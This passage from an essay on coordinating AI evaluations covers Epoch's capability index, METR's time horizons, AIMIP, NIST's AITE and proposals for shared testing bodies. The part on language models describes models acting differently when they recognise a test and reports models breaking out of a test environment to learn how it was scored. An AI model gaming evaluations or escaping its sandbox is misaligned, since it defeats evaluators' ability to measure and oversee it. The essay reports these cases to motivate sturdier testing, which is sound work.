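The result depends heavily on model B. If luck had raised B's score on the old test from 88% to 92%, then B, the new test and C would all move up by about 4 points. An equally large error near 50% would have moved them by less than 2 points, so a nearly saturated test, on which the best models score close to the maximum, is less reliable for linking scores. The result also depends on the slope. If the new test had a slope of 0.2, C's lead over A would shrink from 40 points to 30. Two models per test are too few to estimate slopes, so Epoch AI needs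 many models.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, the range where scores carry the most information. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because it fits all the data together, adding a benchmark can slightly change a model's index value even if nobody has retested the model. Dated editions would solve this problem by letting people say which edition a value comes from, as climate scientists can with CMIP5 and CMIP6.

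The method fills in many missing scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied an earlier version to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The ranking broadly matched users' experience, placing GPT-5 above o3, for example. But a single number does not describe every model well. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four abilities instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

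A more basic problem is that the scores were not all produced in the same way. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself, consistently, but took other scores from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model. In the international network's first exercise, changing the prompt alone moved one model's reading score by nine points. Statistical methods can adjust for a test's difficulty, but not for unrecorded differences in scaffolding between models. Epoch AI also acknowledges that scores from developers' own reports may be cherry-picked, and tries to limit the bias with its own tests and independent leaderboards. The ECI is a good way to recover a trend from uncoordinated tests, but these problems with its data are a reason to coordinate future tests. Epoch AI names better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as a task for future work.

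### How METR's time horizon moved to new tasks

METR avoids the need for a shared model by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. If a model succeeds on well over half of one-hour tasks and well under half of four-hour tasks, its time horizon is between one and four hours.

To calculate a model's 50% time horizon, METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs, and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. This is much like the ECI formula, except that METR bases difficulty on human times instead of estimating it from the models' scores. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks with very uneven results. GPT-5 had a time horizon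 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An hour of expert work should mean the same in any set of tasks, so METR can add longer tasks without changing the scale. It released its first set in March 2025 and later a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, using the same method. METR keeps the results of both online. But the larger set soon became too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the set had too few long tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

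The second extension came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used harder tasks and found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Without the new tasks, METR could have said only that the best models' time horizons exceeded 16 hours.

How well the scale carries over depends on the estimates of how long tasks take people. People rarely have 30 hours to spend on a test, and Cotra notes that METR more often has to guess the times for long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of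 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, that would distort the trend as well, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

Equal steps in the time a task takes humans may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time estimated across both ranges averages two rather different kinds of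 progress.

The scale is also easier to extend to longer tasks than to different kinds of task. The November update includes open-ended work that software cannot score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing a story in MIT Technology Review). A time horizon of 27 hours on checkable software tasks would not have predicted this failure.

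Still, the ECI and the time horizon agree quite well. Ho and colleagues used the ECI to predict the logarithm of time horizons and explained 85% of the variation. Because both measures draw on many programming tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures, but it makes it less likely that either trend comes from a quirk of its method.

METR has no announced rounds, but it does have a useful rule against selective publication. Once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend, it publishes the result.

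### Who brings the results together?

UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), it covers two years of tests on more than 30 models in cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

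The Trends Report is a synthesis by a tester with access to unreleased models, but it is incomplete as an assessment cycle. It looks back over tests that the institute had run for other purposes, mostly as models appeared. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the results as aggregated to show high-level trends. Readers who have only the aggregates can't check whether the tasks behind a rising trend stayed the same. This is a serious gap because in 2024 the institute changed its software engineering tasks between two reports a month apart, and the average hid the change. In October 2026, the institute's website still linked to only one Trends Report.

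UK AISI repeats some of its tests. It uses a narrow set of hacking tasks to track how long a task models can complete, and found that this length had been doubling every few months, with recent models ahead of the earlier trend. It has also repeatedly measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two recent models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute could build a second Trends Report around series like these if it published the list of tasks and the date of the next round.

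The International AI Safety Report resembles an IPCC report more closely. It is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its advisory panel has members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Between full reports it issues shorter updates, such as the *Second Key Update* (2025) on safeguards and risk management. But the IPCC can draw on simulations that modelling centres ran to a common protocol in time for its deadline, whereas Bengio's team has to use whatever tests other people happened to run. The international network of AI institutes might have supplied the coordinated tests that the report lacks, but its three exercises followed diplomatic meetings and changed subject each time.

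### Would a fixed core last?

The obvious objection to repeating a core set of tests is that models would soon master them. Hugging Face's first tests lasted about a year, METR's enlarged set was nearly saturated within months, and the Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI tested them on it. CMIP doesn't have this problem because its core experiments have no maximum score, so an experiment like abrupt-4xCO2 remains useful as climate models improve.

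The pace also makes long rounds impractical. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would then need people to spend that long on a single task to find out how hard it is. With rounds every six months, time horizons would grow about threefold between rounds, which is more manageable but still expensive.

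Developers may also train on a core set of tests that never changes. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in Chrome's software, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. To find out, testers could try both versions on an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model scored about the same on both, GPT-6 Astra's gap would probably come from its training.

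These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed core alone. CMIP pairs a small, stable core with experiments that change from phase to phase. In an AI version, the changing part would contain the newest and hardest tasks, and the core would only have to make scores comparable from one round to the next. The core could consist of tasks that the best models already solve, as long as other models of interest still fail some of them.

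How long a core lasts depends heavily on the choice of tests. On Epoch AI's figures, a model has to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a shallow one. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that the best models were gaining roughly 15 points a year on the present scale in 2025. At that pace, ARC-AGI would be useful for under a year and WeirdML for more than two. But a shallow test has few questions suited to any one level of ability, so its results are noisier unless it has more questions, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains for tests with a wide spread of difficulty.

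Counting partial progress has a similar effect. For example, Kimi K3 and stronger models differed clearly in the average step they reached on a 32-step network. By contrast, Zero Energy's success rate went straight from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Every core set of AI tasks will eventually stop being useful, and the organisers would have to replace it gradually. This is weaker than CMIP's arrangement because every link between one round and the next adds an error. If each link has an independent error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has an error of about 6 (3 × √4). Running a few old models again in every round would help. Open models are the best candidates because no company can withdraw them, and they lag the frontier by only 4 to 7 months, so they should still solve some of the newer tasks. An institute could start such a series now by taking the best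 open model of each year and running it on every new set of tasks before retiring the old set.

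## The programmes closest to CMIP: AIMIP and NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Two newer programmes have adopted much of CMIP's method. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) runs one of CMIP's own experiments on AI models that simulate weather and climate. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) gives every model the same secret questions. Neither programme tests whether a language model is dangerous, but Google and NVIDIA have entered models in AIMIP, which shows that AI companies will sometimes accept a common experiment and a public archive.

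### AIMIP's experiment

AI weather and climate models learn the atmosphere's behaviour from past weather, whereas conventional models calculate it from the laws of physics. Some models combine the two methods. AI models need up to a thousand times less computing, but few could simulate decades of climate until about two years ago.

Two scientists at European research centres proposed AIMIP in late 2024. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, set out its rules and first results. The experiment closely follows AMIP, which is part of CMIP's mandatory core. Every model receives the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for each month and simulates the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024. The main rules are:

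- The AI part of a model may train only on the years 1979 to 2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. The years 2015 to 2024 are the test.
- The model may not use the carbon dioxide concentration as an input. It rises so steadily that a model could use it as a clock and learn when particular El Niños happened.
- Each group runs the experiment five times, and is asked to repeat it with the sea 2 and 4 degrees warmer everywhere.
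- The output must include temperature, humidity and wind at seven levels of the atmosphere, with CMIP's names, units and file conventions.

The organisers also expect groups to publish their trained models. A typical model's output takes up about 190 gigabytes, and the German Climate Computing Centre stores it for anyone to download.

### What the models got right and wrong

Six groups entered eight models. For the average climate of each region, most of them came closer to ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based American model that Henn and colleagues included for comparison. The best AI models halved the error in quantities such as air temperature near the surface, according to Henn (2026), in *Introducing AIMIP*. They differed much more in how they responded to warming:

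| Group | Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Research | NeuralGCM-HRD | Close to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea |
| University of Washington and NVIDIA | DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather | ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | Warms, but not more than the sea |
| Ai2 | ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Cools |
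| NVIDIA | cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Cools |
| University of Maryland | MD-1.5 | Too weak | Cools |

(Google's other entry, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of the same model.)

Land that cools while the sea warms is physically implausible. The three models that made this mistake had also underestimated the warming of the test decade, which was held back from training, so that earlier error was a useful sign of the problem. The training years alone would not have been enough to reveal it, because cBottle-1.3 reproduced the warming up to 2014 quite well.

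Outsiders soon began to reuse the archive. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models with a large set of physics-based ones. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 degrees between 1981 and 2014. Most runs of the physics-based models warmed by 0.63 to 1.06 degrees, while most runs of the AI models fell between 0.28 degrees of cooling and 1.18 degrees of warming, a range more than three times as wide.

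Baxter and colleagues also found that one model, cBottle-1.3, had memorised part of its training data. High above the equator, the wind changes direction in a cycle of a little over two years, which sea temperatures do not drive. The correlation between the model's wind and ERA5 was 0.98 up to 2014 and −0.1 from 2015. The model generates each moment separately from the sea temperatures and the date, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. They conclude that it was retrieving the winds that had accompanied the same sea temperatures in its training data. A language model that has memorised a benchmark fails in the same way when the questions change.

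Baxter and colleagues ran another experiment that required the trained model as well as its output. ACE2-ERA5, a close relative of Ai2's entry, does use carbon dioxide as an input. When they held carbon dioxide constant but let the sea warm as before, the model's land stopped warming. Physics-based models in a similar experiment keep about two thirds of their land warming. ACE2-ERA5 had so far reached a realistic trend for the wrong reason, and scoring it against ERA5 would not have revealed this.

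A second group reused the archive in the same month for *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026).

### The referees' objections

AIMIP's governance is less neutral than CMIP's. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, leads the project and also entered a model. Brian Henn of Ai2 trained and ran that model and evaluated all the others. He does not seem to have favoured it, since he and his colleagues reported that it failed to reproduce the warming. Baxter and colleagues found the same weakness in the public data, so readers don't have to rely on Henn's fairness.

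The journal's two referees disagreed about the paper. In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, one of them asked for major revisions in August 2026, mainly for these reasons:

- AIMIP has several aims and no main scientific question. The models differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which design choice caused a difference.
- DLESyM trained on data up to June 2016, so it had already seen 18 months of the ten-year test.
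- AI models trained on ERA5 will naturally resemble ERA5 more than GFDL-CM4 does. This does not make them more realistic, and one run of one physics-based model is a thin basis for comparison.
- The groups handled the warmer seas differently. Some models need a sea temperature even for points on land, and only some groups raised these values too.

CMIP also compares complete models, so the first objection matters only if somebody credits a result to one feature of a model's design. The other objections are valid, although Henn and colleagues had disclosed the problem with DLESyM themselves, and Baxter and colleagues have since supplied the wider comparison. In October, the second referee thought the paper was ready to publish.

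The journal also enforced its archiving rules. According to the public review record of *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), an editor objected in June that much of the code was on the software-sharing site GitHub, which is not a permanent archive. He rejected the first fix and accepted the second in late July, after the groups had put everything in permanent archives. An operator that publishes a leaderboard on its own website does not have to meet such a requirement.

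### Why language models are harder to compare

AIMIP could check its models against ERA5, a reconstruction of the past climate based on observations. ERA5 is imperfect, and other reconstructions do not confirm the drying it shows in the lower tropical atmosphere, but climate scientists broadly accept it as a reference for temperature. Language models also have tests with known answers, for example in mathematics. But governments want pre-deployment tests to answer questions such as how many more people could build a biological weapon with a certain model's help, and there is no record of that to check the results against. AIMIP had the same difficulty when it made the sea 4 degrees warmer, since nobody has observed such a world. Its scientists at least knew from physics that the land should not cool, whereas testers of language models have no theory of comparable strength.

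The AIMIP models were also trained on the same public dataset, and the groups disclosed which years they had used. That let the referee identify the one model trained on part of the test data. Developers of frontier models keep most of their training data secret. Climate scientists also get a new year of test data every January, while testers of language models have to write new questions.

Simulated weather is harmless, so the groups could publish all of it. A frontier developer has commercial and sometimes safety reasons to keep its model's weights private. Without the weights, outsiders can vary their questions, but they can't examine the model's internals to find out why it gave a certain answer.

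All eight models in AIMIP do the same job, whereas people use a single language model to write programs, summarise contracts and control other software. The language model is often one part of a larger product. According to UK AISI, members of the international network agree that testers should evaluate whole AI systems as well as models, but they have not settled how.

The most troublesome difference is that a language model can behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose two models would each misbehave in 10% of real situations but never in a situation they recognise as a test. If model A recognises 50% of the test scenarios and model B recognises 90%, testers will see A misbehave in 5% of the scenarios and B in 1%. Model B will look five times safer, though the two are equally dangerous in use. Giving both models identical tasks doesn't fix this, and neither does keeping the tasks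 secret, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen before.

A climate model calculates the weather for 2016 in the same way whether or not anyone is checking. With language models, gaming the test is no longer a hypothetical problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the incident strengthened calls for tests that models have less opportunity to manipulate or memorise.

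### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

AITE deals with memorisation. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July 2026, and the evaluation period began in August. The NIST division that runs it is separate from the centre that tests frontier models before release.

In AITE, a data provider contributes an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how well leading models perform the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST keeps the data from the model providers and scores every model with the same metrics. This would have prevented the problem with FrontierMath, where one tested company held most of the answers.

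NIST's *AITE Overview* says the website will give the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them. If NIST keeps to this, a company will not be able to test many versions and publish only the best, as it can on Arena.

The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images:

| Test | Task | Trials | Example model's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
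| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons) | Estimate how likely it is that an image shows one dot, two dots or none | 641 | Mean squared error: 0.27 |
| Human genome | Judge whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate: 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost: 0.07 |

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained only these scores, all from an open-source system identified only as "Example Model 1". It listed no company or university as a participant.

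Two of the scores are remarkably poor. The average error rate combines two kinds of mistake: rejecting correct variants and accepting wrong ones. If NIST takes the plain average of the two rates, as the name suggests, a coin toss would score 0.50. The example model did worse, and with 10,000 trials this is not bad luck. On quantum dots, a model that knew nothing could give each of the three answers a probability of one third. If the expert labels are certain and NIST averages over the three probabilities, its error would be:

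((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 ≈ 0.22

This also beats the example model's 0.27. NIST should print such baselines beside the scores, because few readers will work them out. The results suggest that better models could score much higher on the tests, but they come from a single unnamed system from autumn 2025, so we can infer almost nothing from them about today's best models.

The July 2026 road map describes four phases of growth but gives no dates for them. In the current phase, NIST will accept "a very limited number" of further tests and models, though it hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. It plans to test models in the order they arrive and to update its summary reports at least once a year, so AITE will work more like a leaderboard with an annual report than like a phase of CMIP.

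None of the three tests concerns safety, so a model could do well on all of them and still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. In its FAQ on the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data and tasks.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding any errors in the expert labels, whereas they could find the missing passages in HELM Arabic. NIST could let an independent scientist inspect a sample of each dataset.

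Frontier developers may have a stronger reason not to take part. The questions stay secret only if the model runs on computers that its developer cannot monitor, so a company might have to hand over a model worth billions of dollars. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material. That may satisfy a university, but a leading AI company would probably want stronger protection before submitting its model to a test on quantum dots.

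### Proposals for a shared body

AITE depends on one government, and AIMIP on volunteers. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a permanent organisation of developers, independent testers and governments. They mainly wanted to fix poor coordination between these groups, which could lead testers to duplicate one another's work and leave some risks unexamined. They also worried that if a law required every model to pass a test by an approved firm, and developers could choose the firm, the most lenient firms would get the most customers.

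Under one version of the proposal, the consortium would certify testers for particular risks, such as biological weapons, and assign them to each new frontier model. It would fix the price of each kind of test so that testers could not undercut one another and unpopular risks would still get attention. Several testers would examine the same model, and each would recommend approval or rejection. Developers could be members, but those with a conflict of interest might have no vote. The proposal cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as an example for funding, since richer countries pay more but every country has one vote.

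This design goes further than CMIP, which does not certify anyone or approve models. But the design does much less than CMIP to establish common experiments. Two certified testers could still run different tasks and get results that cannot be compared, as the American and British institutes did with o1.

More recent proposals divide the work differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a body that would accredit and fund testers and protect their independence. UK AISI also tests models, so the paper goes too far in complaining that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But even UK AISI needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

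Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards authority for frontier AI. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the plan to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American-led body to test frontier models. In September, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the companies intended to model the authority on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Without a similar supervisor, the new authority would let the three companies write the rules for tests of their own products.

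Opponents of a shared body can cite CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, which warns that cooperation takes staff time and possibly money, and should have clear goals. The usual reply is that separate testing takes more resources. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies do not want to arrange access in many different ways or repeat tests that yield the same evidence. If the network's ten members each tested the same five new models a year, the companies would have to arrange access 50 times. If members accepted one another's results, as *Safer together* suggests, five times could be enough. Testing each model at two institutes would be better, because the second could catch the first one's mistakes, and it would still save most of the effort.

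Secrecy is a harder problem. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, and governments want to protect information that would help an attacker. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers argued that developers' own teams were best placed to test what a model can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues answer that international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, which are at least as sensitive. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because nuclear inspectors work under treaties and a consortium would start without any.

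A more practical reply is to share different information with different people. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommends that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The companies already exchange some safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of how they do this are public. Competitors can evidently share information confidentially, though the public may learn little from it.

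Rivalry between states is the most serious objection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare AI tests with labels on organic food. A country can keep falsely labelled food out of its shops even if another country tolerates the labels, but a dangerous AI model could do harm across borders, so a consortium protects its members only if most countries that build such models take part. At present, countries are setting up more schemes of their own. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* calls the result a "cacophony" and lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since the network began. *Safer together* adds that if institutes divide the work, a diplomatic quarrel that ended their cooperation could leave them with gaps. The British lost their early access to American models in September, even though the institutes had not quarrelled.

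As a fallback, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest beginning with a few willing testers and at least one willing developer, or with national consortia that could link up later. AIMIP supports the first option, since it went from a proposal to published results in about a year and a half without a treaty or a new international organisation. A similar project for language models could start with open-weight models and harmless tasks, since neither requires a government's permission. It would not show whether the most capable models are safe, but the testers would have a working protocol to offer when a developer or a government was ready to join.
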